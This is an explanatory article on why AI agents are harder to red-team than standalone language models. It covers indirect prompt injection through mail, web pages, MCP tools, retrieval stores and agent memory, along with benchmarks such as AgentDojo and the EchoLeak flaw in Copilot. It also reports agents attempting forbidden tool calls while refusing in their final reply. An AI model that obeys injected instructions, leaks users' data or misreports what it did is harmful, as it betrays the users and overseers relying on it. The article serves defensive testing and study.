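# Why AI agents give red teams more to test than language models: data access, tool access and third-party tools

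## What are red teaming and AI agents?

Red teaming means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail, as an adversary would. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can look things up and take actions toward a goal as well as answer questions. When researchers began to red-team language models, they only had to type prompts and check the replies for failures. An agent also takes in emails, web pages and the output of other people's software, and may be able to send messages, make payments or run code. A red team therefore has more places to attack from and more kinds of damage to look for.

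A language model receives text and returns text. Software first converts the input into tokens, whole numbers that stand for words or pieces of words. The model then produces more tokens one at a time, predicting each from all the tokens before it. The text available to the model at each step is its context, which can include the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far and any document the user has pasted in. The context window is the maximum number of tokens allowed for input and output combined. A standalone model is a language model with no tools or outside data, so its input comes only from the developer's instructions and the user.

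### The agent loop

To make an agent, developers wrap a program around the model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this program in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, which runs on the user's own computer. Suppose the user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README, the file that introduces the project to newcomers. The program first assembles a prompt from general instructions, a description of every tool the model may call, notes on which folders the agent may change and, at the end, the user's request. Each tool description is text that gives the tool's name, a line or two on what it does, and the inputs it takes. All of this is in the model's context before any tool runs.

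The model then returns either a final answer or a request to call a tool. In this case it requests a command that prints the README. The model cannot run the command itself, so the surrounding program runs it, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model, which may request another call based on the file's contents. The cycle repeats until the model returns a message for the user without a tool call. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, and the closing message may be a single sentence because the main output is the changed file on the user's disk.

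In Codex, each new prompt contains the previous one unchanged, with the latest output added at the end. The program replaces this history with a shorter version only when the conversation grows too long. So a sentence in the output of the third tool call is normally still in the context at the thirtieth, along with the user's request.

Many of the tools come from third parties rather than the agent's developer or user. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) presented the Model Context Protocol (MCP) as an open standard. MCP lets anyone offer data or tools through a "server" that any compatible agent can connect to. It has belonged to a foundation under the Linux Foundation since December 2025, and *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure* (McCaffrey, 2026) calls it the standard way to connect agents to outside tools. A plugin is an add-on package that gives an assistant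 new functions. A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads when a task calls for it.

Codex confines its built-in command tool to a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, but Bolin notes that the sandbox does not cover third-party tools from MCP servers, which have to enforce their own limits. An MCP server can also change which tools it offers during a conversation.

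### Red teaming before agents

*Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) traces red teaming to the Cold War simulations of the 1960s, which the US military ran to anticipate Soviet threats. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, broadly defines AI red teaming as a structured process for probing AI systems and products for harmful capabilities, harmful outputs or threats to infrastructure. *STAR* (2024) adopts this definition.

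Red teaming was usually narrower for standalone models. A tester played the user, tried to draw out text that the model was supposed to withhold, and graded the reply. In 2016, developers saw what could happen without such tests when Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay, which hostile users had provoked into posting racist and sexual tweets. But people had to write the test questions by hand, which was expensive and limited how many they could try.

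In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used one language model to write test questions for another, a DeepMind chatbot with 280 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). A classifier, a smaller model that recognises offensive text, marked the replies. The chatbot gave offensive replies to 18,444 of half a million questions, or 3.7%. The researchers then trained the question-writing model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for questions that provoked offensive replies, and the share rose above 40%. However, 78% of the questions now contained the word "invisible", because training had settled on one kind of question that worked. Testing with these questions would therefore reveal a lot about one weakness but little about others.

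Later in 2022, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues went back to human testers for *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, recruiting 324 crowdworkers. Each worker held short conversations with an assistant, picked the more harmful of two replies at every turn and, at the end, rated their own success from 0 to 4. The 38,961 attacks covered models of three sizes and four types, from a plain language model to one that Anthropic had trained on human feedback to be helpful and harmless. Larger models of that last type were harder to attack successfully, while the other types showed no trend with size. The ratings were subjective because the researchers deliberately left "harmful" undefined and relied on the workers' judgement. About 50 of the workers produced some 80% of the attacks.

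The two projects differ in who asks the questions, but in both, the attacker is the user and the harm is something in the reply, such as an insult, a dangerous instruction or a private phone number from the training data.

### Prompt injection

Companies soon built products on these models, often by joining their own instructions to whatever the user typed. In September 2022, Riley Goodside showed that the typed text could override the instructions. He told GPT-3, an OpenAI model, to translate a text that contained an instruction to disregard the translation request and write something else, and the model followed the instruction in the text. *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) proposed the name prompt injection for this kind of attack.

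NIST (2025), the US standards institute, divides prompt injection into two forms according to who attacks. In direct prompt injection, the system's main user types the hostile instructions. A jailbreak is a closely related attack in which the user tries to get round restrictions on what the model may output. In indirect prompt injection, a third party places the instructions in material that the model will take in later, such as a web page or an email. The third party doesn't need access to the system, only the ability to write something the system will read, and the person harmed is often the user.

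*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) describes indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in text that an application fetches for the model. Earlier work on hostile prompts assumed that the attacker was the person talking to the model. The researchers demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and test applications of their own.

 

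In one demonstration, the chat sidebar of Microsoft's Edge browser read the page the user had open, and text invisible to the user steered the model. Greshake and colleagues also described other routes, such as an email to someone whose assistant processes incoming mail, and consequences ranging from data theft to messages that spread themselves between mailboxes. Their demonstrations showed that the attack was possible but did not establish how often it would work.

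*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), uses the term "agent hijacking" for an indirect injection that makes an agent take harmful actions its user never intended. Putting hostile text in a tool's description is usually called "tool poisoning".

Indirect injection is possible because trusted instructions and untrusted data reach the model as one stream of text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that instructs a model to score a CV against the job's requirements. The system then adds the CV, in which the candidate has hidden a line telling the model to approve it. A human recruiter would recognise the line as a trick, but the model only predicts the next token from the tokens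 it has been given, and nothing in that process stops it from following the line as an instruction.

SQL injection, a decades-old attack on databases, looks similar because text that someone types into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent this by passing the user's text separately from the command, so the database never executes it. In 2022 Willison hoped for an equivalent fix for language models, but by April 2023 he thought one would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, with their current design. David C considers the comparison dangerous because it encourages developers to expect a complete fix that may never come.

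Developers try to mark the difference between instructions and outside data. Codex, for instance, gives each message in the prompt a role, which indicates how much weight its content should have. Marking outside data and training models to prioritize instructions can make an injection less likely to succeed. Neither guarantees that the model will ignore an injection, so testers have to measure how often attacks succeed.

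### Attack success rate

The attack success rate is the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. If a red team tries 200 attacks and 20 succeed, the rate is 10%. The 3.7% that Perez and colleagues measured is an attack success rate where the goal was an offensive reply.

An attack success rate depends on who or what judges success. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where two systems each fail on exactly half of the attacks, and an automatic judge classifies about 80% of each system's replies correctly. The judge undercounts successful attacks on one system and overcounts them on the other, so the measured rates are 46% and 60%. The first system looks safer, but only because of the judge's errors.

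The number of attempts matters even more. If an attack has probability *p* of working on one try, and the tries are independent, the probability that it works at least once in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. An attack that works one time in ten has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. Chouldechova and colleagues found published comparisons that ignore this. In one, a new jailbreaking method scored 89% and an older one 31%, but the new method could select a success from 392 replies per prompt, while the older method had only one reply. With 392 tries, even a prompt that works one time in a hundred has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once.

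An average can also hide large differences between attacks. Suppose half of a red team's attacks work one time in five and the other half never work. The average success rate on a single attempt is again 10%, but the chance of at least one success in ten attempts with the same attack is only about 45%, because half of the attacks fail however often they are repeated.

CAISI found that repeated attacks were more likely to succeed against an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from October 2024. Its staff used AgentDojo, a set of simulated environments for testing agents, and tried to hijack the agent into performing five malicious tasks, including running a harmful script and emailing the user's files to a stranger. The average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If every attack had a 57% chance of success on each try, 25 tries would have raised the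 rate to practically 100%, so some attacks must have failed almost every time while others worked almost at once.

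## What changes for the tester when a model becomes an agent?

An office assistant for one employee might read her mail and the files colleagues share with her, send mail in her name, and book meetings through a calendar tool that an outside company wrote and runs. Without this access, it would be a standalone model. The table adds the access one piece at a time.

| Access added | New places where hostile text can enter | New harms to look for | What the red team needs |
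|---|---|---|---|
| None (standalone model) | The employee's messages and anything she pastes in | A harmful or false reply | Prompts and a way to grade replies |
| Reading mail | Any incoming email or attachment | A stranger's text distorts a summary or an answer | A mailbox full of believable mail |
| Reading shared files | Any file that a colleague or outside partner can edit | Confidential material turns up in an answer meant for someone else | A file store with realistic permissions |
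| Sending mail | Replies to what the assistant sent | Private data leaves the company; her contacts receive fraudulent mail from her address | A mail system that records outgoing mail without delivering it |
| The outside calendar tool | The tool's description, its output, and invitations from strangers | False or deleted meetings; private details in what the assistant passes to the tool | A copy of the tool that testers control, and a check for changes to the real one |

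Letting an assistant send mail gives attackers almost no new way to reach it, but it lets them do more through the existing ones. A hostile email can spoil the summary that a read-only assistant shows an employee, but if the assistant can also send mail, the same email might lead it to forward the employee's files to the attacker. The red team therefore has to retest the mailbox and the shared files whenever the assistant gains a new action.

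### Who the attacker is

Testers of a standalone model play the user. Testers of the office assistant also have to play people the employee will never meet. Dehghantanha (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents with Sajad Homayoun as co-author, lists five kinds of attacker:

- an outsider with no special access, who sends the agent prompts or links as any user could
- someone who controls content the agent reads, and who may never use the agent at all
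- a supply-chain attacker, who tampers with a component the agent depends on
- an insider who can change the agent's instructions or settings
- someone who has taken over a service the agent trusts

The calendar company could thus be entirely honest and still deliver hostile text after a break-in.

An agent's resistance to one type of attacker poorly predicts its resistance to another. In one set of tasks in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), the success rate of attacks on an agent running GPT-5.4 was 46.5 percentage points higher when the user made the malicious request than when the request was hidden in the agent's surroundings. Entry points also need separate tests, and *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) examines whether comparisons between models hold from one entry point to another.

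A red team that looks only for hostile text would miss failures that occur without an attacker. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test of agents by government institutes from eight countries and the European Commission. Some tasks came from a malicious user and others hid an injection in a file. A third group was harmless but easy to get wrong, such as a request to send information to someone who shares a name with another contact. The safe response is usually to ask which person the user means.

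### Harm in words and harm in actions

For some tasks in the joint test, the testers took questions written for chatbots, changed "how can I do this" to "do this for me", and supplied tools for doing it. A chatbot that answers has only given someone instructions they may never use, but an agent that carries out the request has already done the harm.

A model that refuses a harmful request in chat may still carry it out when it has tools. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five open models matched requests, once as plain chat and once with tools for actions such as wiring money or changing a student's grade. Of the harmful requests that a model refused in chat, between 10% (Command R 7B) and 52% (Qwen3-14B) led to an unsafe tool call in the tool version. Some of this gap may come from wording, because only the tool versions named specific tools. Command R's rate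 was low because it rarely called tools. It did so on only 11% of all the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe.

An agent can attempt a forbidden call and still refuse the request in its final message. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six leading models of early 2026 and found that all six did this at least occasionally. The worst case was GPT-5.2 under instructions that encouraged tool use, where it attempted the call in 211 of the 266 runs in which it refused. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 under the same instructions, the share was about 7%. Some of these calls may have been exploratory, with the model refusing after it saw the results, but in a live system the agent would already have opened the patient's records.

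Even if the office assistant says it won't share a file, it may have emailed the file anyway, so the tester has to check the outgoing mail.

Agents did much worse in the joint test than chatbots had in an earlier one. *International joint testing exercise*, a summary from the UK AI Security Institute, gives best pass rates in any language of about 57% for one agent and 35% for the other, compared with about 99% in the earlier conversational tests. The comparison is rough because the models and topics differed between the exercises. Passing also required more than safety, since an agent that refused both the injected instruction and the user's harmless task was counted as a failure.

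### Judging success and building the test

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) judges attacks by the state of the simulated environment. When a run ends, a short program checks whether the attacker's email was sent or the money was transferred. The paper rejects using a language model as judge because the judge would have to read the same hostile text as the agent, and a good injection might hijack both. Model judges can also be unreliable without being hijacked. In the joint test, the two judges disagreed with human reviewers on about 23% and 28% of runs, and for most languages they were more lenient than the humans.

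A state check also guards against the opposite mistake, which is to record a leak because an agent says it has leaked a secret when nothing has left the system. *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts a leak only if protected information reached someone without permission to see it. But a check program finds only the harms it was written to detect. Reviewers in the joint test also read each agent's trajectory, the full record of its steps, because an agent can behave unsafely even when the result is harmless.

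Effects also last longer with an agent. A new conversation with a standalone model normally carries nothing over from earlier ones, but the office assistant's sent mail, calendar entries and edited files remain after the run, and it may read them again later. Dehghantanha's survey records how long each kind of attack can persist: an injected prompt usually lasts for a session, while hostile text in the agent's long-term memory or in a searchable document collection can remain until someone removes it.

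Whatever one attack leaves behind can affect the next, so Zhou and colleagues restore each application to a prepared state between runs. But a reset also removes any attack meant to take effect later. To catch a delayed attack, a tester has to treat several sessions as one test and reset only at the end.

Testers have to build the test scenario before the first attack. Each of the 46 scenarios in GreyZone specifies an application, its starting state, a security policy, the violation the attacker wants, what the attacker may access, and a program that decides whether the violation happened. For an office assistant, the policy might forbid sending salary files outside the company. The attacker might have only an outside email address, and the checking program would search outgoing mail for salary data. Zhou and colleagues used real open-source applications but replaced the outside services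 with imitations, such as a simulated Gmail for an email agent.

An agent's access to data and tools makes it harder to interpret a test that finds no violation, because the agent may have resisted the attack or the attack may never have reached it. Zhou and colleagues ran four automated red-teaming services on the same 46 scenarios. Each service achieved a verified violation in only 21% to 25% of its attempts, and together the four succeeded in 18 scenarios. A company that used only one service could easily conclude that its agent was secure when the service's attacks were weak.

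### How the cases multiply

AgentDojo shows how quickly the tester's work grows. For each of four simulated environments, Debenedetti and colleagues wrote a list of user tasks, such as paying a bill, and a list of attacker goals, which they call injection tasks, such as sending money to the attacker's account. They paired every task with every goal in the same environment.

| Environment | User tasks | Attacker goals | Security cases |
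|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (mail, calendar, files) | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (team messages, web pages) | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

An environment with *u* user tasks and *g* attacker goals gives *u* × *g* cases, one for each pair of task and goal. The pairing matters because the user's task determines what the agent reads and which tools it uses. An injection in an email does nothing if the agent never opens that email, so AgentDojo records the tool calls each task requires and places the hostile text where the agent will come across it.

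Each new attacker goal in Workspace adds 40 cases, one for each user task. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, the version that UK AISI now maintains, has 14 goals there, which makes 560 cases. An extended variant gives the agent a terminal, where it can run commands on a computer. This adds two user tasks and one attacker goal, which raises the total to 42 × 15 = 630 cases, one more than in the whole original benchmark.

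Testers also need to repeat attacks, which multiplies the work again, because an attack that fails once may succeed later. Trying each of the original 629 cases 25 times would take 15,725 runs, and those would cover only one wording of the attack against one agent. Debenedetti and colleagues compared four wordings and found that the choice made a large difference.

A test of a standalone model can have far more cases than AgentDojo's 629. Perez and colleagues, for example, put half a million questions to a chatbot in 2022. But each of those cases was one question and one reply, whereas an AgentDojo task can take up to 18 tool calls in a simulated environment that someone had to build. The same 27 goals recur throughout the 629 cases, so each case is not a separate weakness.

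The count is too low in another respect, because AgentDojo pairs tasks and goals only within a single environment. No attack starts in an email and targets the user's bank account, for example, but real assistants increasingly connect many services. In *X-AgentRed*, Jung, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated 30 services with a total of 914 tools and looked for harm that arises while an agent carries out a harmless request. In one example, the user asks the agent to email a report to the client contact listed in a shared document. Every step is permitted, but the agent sends an internal report outside the company. With 914 tools, there are 835,396 possible sequences of two calls and about 764 million of three. Most would make no sense, but there are too many to test them all and find the ones that do. On average, even the broadest of the three testing methods compared in the paper used only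 41.5% of the tools.

AgentDojo reports the attack success rate alongside two measures of usefulness: the share of user tasks the agent completes when there is no attack, and the share of cases in which it completes the user's task correctly despite an attack. Judged by attack success rate alone, an agent that did nothing would get a perfect security score. Debenedetti and colleagues found a milder form of this problem in 2024, when weaker models sometimes looked safer because they couldn't finish the attacker's task.

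### A survey of the whole subject

Dehghantanha's survey covers the subject much more broadly than any one benchmark. It draws on about 40 sources read in full, selected from about 100 candidates. The survey classifies attacks by the attacker's goal, the point of entry, the conditions the attack needs, its path through the system and how long its effects last. The seven goals are stealing data, corrupting the agent's behaviour, gaining unauthorised access, wasting resources, fraud, planting a lasting foothold and compromising a supplier. Entry points include prompts, retrieved documents, tools, cloud services, the agent's memory, other agents and the supply chain.

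The paths show how these combine. In one, hostile content reaches the model and directly triggers a tool call, as when an email makes the office assistant forward a file. In another, the attacker uses one tool to set up an attack through a second. Each step can look harmless by itself, so a tester who examines tool calls one at a time may miss the attack.

The survey also proposes eight measures. The *unsafe action rate* is the share of test scenarios in which the agent breaks a rule, while the *policy adherence rate* is the share of all its actions that comply. An agent can look safe by one measure and unsafe by the other. Suppose the office assistant takes 20 actions in each of ten scenarios, and its only violations are forwarding a confidential file once in each of two scenarios. Its policy adherence rate is 99%, but its unsafe action rate is 20%. The *out-of-role action rate* is the share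 of actions that fall outside what the agent's role allows.

*Privilege-escalation distance* is the smallest number of steps between untrusted input and a sensitive action. In the office assistant, an email reaches the model and the model calls the mail tool, so the distance is two. If the employee has to approve each message, the distance is three. The basic version of this measure counts every step equally, so an approval she clicks without reading adds as much distance as one she considers carefully.

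The *retrieval risk score* is an average of the risk of the documents the agent has fetched, weighted towards those it relies on most. Averaging seems a weak choice because one hostile document may be all the attacker needs. If the weights are equal, one hostile document with a risk of 1 and nine harmless documents with a risk of 0 give a score of only 0.1.

Two measures are the time until someone contains an attack and the time until half of the affected systems have a fix. The last of the eight measures is how much money an attacker is expected to cost the operator over a set period, for instance by triggering expensive calls. The survey defines all eight but gives no scores for actual agents, so how well the measures work in practice is still unknown.

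### Is this just an old security problem?

A security engineer might say that none of this is new. CAISI, part of NIST, calls agent hijacking "the latest incarnation of an age-old computer security problem", in which a system fails to separate trusted instructions from untrusted data.

Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that AI red teaming is a specialised branch of the red teaming that security professionals have practised for decades. Those professionals begin with a threat model, which describes who might attack and what they want. They agree on rules of engagement, which set out what testers may touch and are clearly needed when the system under test can send real email. They also have established ways to warn the maker about a flaw before it becomes public.

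Some of the work is ordinary software testing, because an attacker who can break into the calendar tool's server does not need to fool the model. Dehghantanha's survey cites research that found 19 flaws across 11 agent frameworks, each of which could let an attacker run code on the machine. Testing the whole office assistant therefore takes both conventional and AI red teams, but the two have worked largely apart. In a review that Sinha and colleagues cite, none of the 69 papers on conventional red teams described an attack on an AI component, and none of the 99 on AI red teams described scanning the surrounding software for weaknesses.

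The old methods are less useful for fixing a flaw and proving that the fix works. David C warns that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, as SQL injection does. He compares the model to a "confused deputy", a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into misusing its access. Developers can fix a conventional confused deputy, but he considers language models "inherently confusable".

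Sinha and colleagues accept that many AI flaws have no known fix, but they point out that the same is true of some conventional security flaws. Engineers manage Spectre, a family of weaknesses in modern processors, with partial fixes and layers of protection because no general fix exists. Sinha and colleagues also concede that AI failures are harder to predict and explain than most software bugs. Others conclude from such differences that AI needs its own disclosure centres and bug-bounty programmes. The case for combining AI and security teams seems stronger, since an attacker will use whichever weakness is easier to exploit.

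A passed test is weaker evidence for an agent than for most software, because the same request can produce different behaviour on different runs. The result is therefore a rate with sampling error. Dehghantanha's survey recommends rerunning security tests whenever the system changes, which is standard practice in software. It suggests running 100 trials per entry point and rejecting a change if the unsafe action rate at any entry point rises by more than two percentage points. But 100 trials are often too few for that threshold. If the true rate is 10%, chance alone typically moves a 100-trial result by about three points. At that rate, a team would need about 1,800 trials of each version to bring the standard error of the difference between two versions down to one point.

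Ordinary tests are still just as useful for the parts of the system that are not language models. David C advises developers to assume that an attacker who controls the model can use every tool the model can reach, and to set fixed limits on the model. If the company's mail server blocks salary files from leaving, a tester can check that rule directly, without persuading the model to break it.

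## How does access to data add to what must be tested?

Giving an agent access to data creates two risks. Outsiders may be able to put instructions into what it reads, and the agent may leak private information. Testers have to check for each risk separately, because a hijacked agent can do damage without leaking anything, and an agent can leak data without being attacked. An outsider can steal data through an agent only if they can get instructions into what it reads and the agent has both access to private data and a way to send it out.

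Willison (2025) named this combination in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. Its three parts are access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. Removing any one of them from the office assistant would prevent the theft. If outsiders could not write anything the assistant reads, they could not instruct it. If it had no access to private data, they could still spoil its answers but would find nothing to steal. If it could not send anything out, they could make it collect the employee's files but not deliver them.

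An agent can send data out in ways that are less obvious than email. Willison points out that any tool that requests a web address can carry data out in the request, even if it only loads an image. A link that the user clicks can do the same. An assistant that its makers consider read-only may therefore still be able to leak data.

Willison listed 17 products and features in which this kind of attack had worked, starting with ChatGPT in April 2023. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route used to send the data out. Such a fix does not stop the model from following hostile instructions, so a new tool that provides another route can make the theft possible again. Willison advises users to avoid combining all three parts.

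### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security told Microsoft that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot send private data to an attacker. Copilot is an office assistant that answers questions using the user's files and messages. The researchers called the flaw EchoLeak, and its official identifier is CVE-2025-32711.

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the assistant could read the user's mailbox, OneDrive storage, Office files and Teams chats, and the company's internal SharePoint sites. Copilot's permission system limited it to what the user was entitled to see, but this gave no protection against the attacker, who wanted the user's own data.

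The attack could take whatever was in Copilot's context. SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that this included information from the user's earlier chats with it. The user did not have to click a link or even open the email. The attack began when the user later asked Copilot about a related subject and Copilot found the email while looking for an answer. A tester who sent the email and only watched the inbox would have seen nothing happen.

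*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) notes that the attack got past several protections, including a classifier Microsoft had built to detect injections. Microsoft finished fixing the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install, and it published an advisory on 11 June. The flaw, which researchers had found, received a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, but The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* reported no evidence of malicious use.

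Copilot has had similar flaws since. Microsoft describes CVE-2026-42824 as a command injection that lets an unauthorised attacker "disclose information over a network", which is almost exactly how it described EchoLeak. Microsoft has fully mitigated CVE-2026-42824 and another flaw from 2026, CVE-2026-26129.

### Mail, web pages and code

Anyone who knows the employee's address can send her an email. A hostile email stays in her mailbox until someone deletes it, and an assistant that searches old mail may find it months later. Fewer people can edit a shared document, but they may include outside partners, and planted text can remain for as long as the document does. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, warns that an injection may work without any input from the user. Testers therefore also need to test anything the assistant does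 unprompted, such as summarising new mail.

An agent that visits only reputable sites can still read text from strangers, because web pages can include material from people other than the site's owner. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl for text addressed to AI systems. Site operators had placed 80.6% of the injections. Another 17.6% were in material that other people had supplied to a platform, such as job advertisements, and 1.8% were in comments and similar posts.

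Many of these injections were old. When the researchers found an archived copy of a page from a year earlier, it already contained an injection in 65.8% of cases. This figure is biased towards long-lived injections, because the sample excluded pages that had lost theirs before October 2025. By January 2026, however, the researchers could no longer find about a third of the injections that had been in ordinary page elements.

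Code repositories often mix public and private material. On GitHub, a site for sharing code, any user can normally file an issue, such as a bug report, in a public repository. Willison describes a flaw involving GitHub's own MCP server, which could read public issues, read private repositories and publish proposed code changes, so one tool supplied all three parts of the trifecta. Text that an attacker plants in an issue generally stays readable after the maintainers close the issue. Planting text in the code itself is harder because a maintainer normally has to accept it, but anyone who then copies the repository also gets the text.

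### Retrieval stores

A retrieval store is a collection of documents that software searches for the model. For each question, the software picks the passages that match best and adds them to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *DenialRAG* (2026) lists ways hostile text can get into the store, including Wikipedia edits, indexed web pages, company wikis, shared documentation and imports from third parties. If the store keeps its own copy of a document, the hostile text stays in the store even after someone corrects the original.

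Retrieval software ranks passages by relevance, not trustworthiness. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), designers of these systems expected hostile questions from users but did not plan for hostile documents. The survey cites a 2024 experiment in which planting as few as five documents in a collection of more than 10,000 corrupted over 90% of the targeted answers. Results may differ on current systems.

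A planted document can do harm without containing any instructions. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) examines how a document that resembles the user's question can push genuine evidence out of the search results. If the software passes on the five best matches and all five are an attacker's pages, the model receives only the attacker's version, and its answer will be wrong even if it ignores every injected instruction. The tester therefore has to check which documents the software retrieved as well as what the model did with them.

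### Memory kept between sessions

Many agents save notes in one session and load them in later ones. Outsiders usually cannot write to this memory directly, but the agent writes its notes from what it has read, so text from an email or web page can end up there. The agent may then treat that text as established fact, because current systems do not reliably record where a note came from.

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, identify four ways agents come to save something:

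- an input explicitly asks the agent to remember it
- the developer's instructions call for saving anything relevant
- the software summarises a long session
- the agent turns a finished task into a reusable procedure

Only the first requires a visible request to remember, so a filter that looks for such requests will miss many attacks. The researchers tested two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, and counted an attack as successful if the planted text or a paraphrase ended up in memory. On average, about half of the attacks succeeded. Commercial assistants have the same weakness. In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), outside content led ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini models to store false memories about the user.

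An attacker needs only one successful write to an agent's memory, and the effects may not appear until much later. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) measured this in *MemoryDojo* by joining AgentDojo tasks into sequences of sessions. They added hostile text to one tool output in the first session, then let the agent continue with ordinary tasks. Each later session started with a fresh context, so the text could return only through memory. They ran the same sequences with five memory systems.

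The table gives results for an agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna. The attacks were adaptive, meaning the researchers developed them against the specific system being tested.

| Memory system | Attack succeeded in the first session | Attack succeeded in at least one later session | Share of all later sessions affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 19% | 71% | 44% |
| Graphiti | 4% | 30% | 9% |
| Letta | 26% | 51% | 46% |
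| Mem0 | 10% | 40% | 21% |
| Memora | 25% | 67% | 30% |

The middle column overstates the difference because one success in any later session was enough for a sequence to count, and a sequence had seven or eight later sessions on average. The last column allows for this and is still higher than the first for every system.

A one-session test can rank two attacks in the wrong order. Against Graphiti, the researchers' original wording succeeded in 23% of first sessions and the adaptive version in 4%. Later, however, the adaptive version affected 30% of runs, compared with 25% for the original.

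The attack's success also depends on what is already in memory. When Yang and colleagues first filled the memory with about 50 harmless conversations, the attack never succeeded in a later session with Letta, which had previously had the largest share of later sessions affected. With Memora, the attack affected only about 5% of later sessions, but 45% of runs still had at least one affected session. A test that starts with an empty memory may therefore poorly predict how an attack would affect an assistant that someone has used for a year.

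Deleting the original note may not end the attack, because an agent that acts on planted text may save a record of what it did, which creates another copy. In the adaptive tests with Graphiti, about 18% of the later sessions that retrieved planted text got it only from such copies. *MemSecBench* (2026) therefore tests repair as well as the first write and later use. Every combination of agent and model it tested was susceptible.

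### Hostile content found in 2026

Researchers wrote all of the attacks in these experiments. Injections on the public web are mostly cruder and have other purposes. Khodayari and colleagues found them on about eight pages per million in their main sample. Across that sample and two other sources, they confirmed 15,387 injections, about 87% of them invisible to human visitors. The largest group was meant to disrupt AI systems, mostly by making them produce garbage. Thousands of others were meant to protect a site's content from reuse or to expose automated visitors. Only 13 were meant to steal data, and nine of those targeted only the model's system prompt. The search relied on known phrases, so the true total is higher.

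The researchers also gave 13 models pages containing 100 of these injections and asked for summaries. The models followed the injected instruction in about 1.6% of 5,200 trials. The rate reached 8% for small models given the page as plain text, because the conversion removes the markup that shows a passage is hidden. The rate was 0.2% for raw pages, but about a quarter of those trials failed, largely because the pages were too long for some models. A red team should therefore give models pages in the same form as the real product does. These models could only write a summary, so the trials do not show what an agent with tools would have done.

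Google reported in April 2026 that malicious injections in its scans of the public web had increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. But it found few attempts at data theft and little sophistication. The scans left out most social media.

Security vendors have reported more serious aims, but in a small number of cases. Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, from April 2026, describes ten injections on live sites, whose aims included financial fraud, destroying data and stealing access keys. In March, Palo Alto Networks' research group, Unit 42, reported its first case of an injection meant to get an advertisement past an AI reviewer. Both companies sell protection against such attacks.

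Businesses are also trying to influence what assistants remember. In February 2026 Microsoft, which sells security products too, reported 50 different examples of this from 31 companies over 60 days. "Summarize with AI" buttons on the companies' websites also told the reader's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft found that the effect varied between assistants and over time, but did not report how often the instructions worked.

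Most of this evidence counts attempts, and nearly all of it comes from places that outsiders can search, which excludes private mailboxes. The rarity of data theft on web pages is therefore weak evidence about the risk from an email like the one in EchoLeak.

### Leaks without an attacker

The lethal trifecta describes data theft, but data can also leak by accident, which requires only private data and a way to send it out. In one simulated case from Jung and colleagues, a user asks an agent to sort out a customer's disputed subscription and send a summary to the billing team. The agent takes 12 steps across four services, collecting the customer's address, purchases, refunds and internal support notes. It then posts all of this to the billing team's channel, which the company shares with an outside collections agency.

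To find such cases, Jung and colleagues had a model work out what each of their 914 simulated tools needs before it can run and what it changes. They linked two tools if the first could supply something the second needed, which gave 29,367 links, about 3.5% of all possible two-call sequences. They then started from a tool that could cause harm and followed the links backwards to build a path. Finally, a model wrote a harmless user request and a setting in which that path could go wrong.

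The researchers generated 250 scenarios for each of four agents. Scenarios ended in harm 7.6% of the time for Claude Opus 4.8, 18.0% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 19.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 31.6% for GLM-5.2. Harm included leaks as well as damage such as lost data or money.

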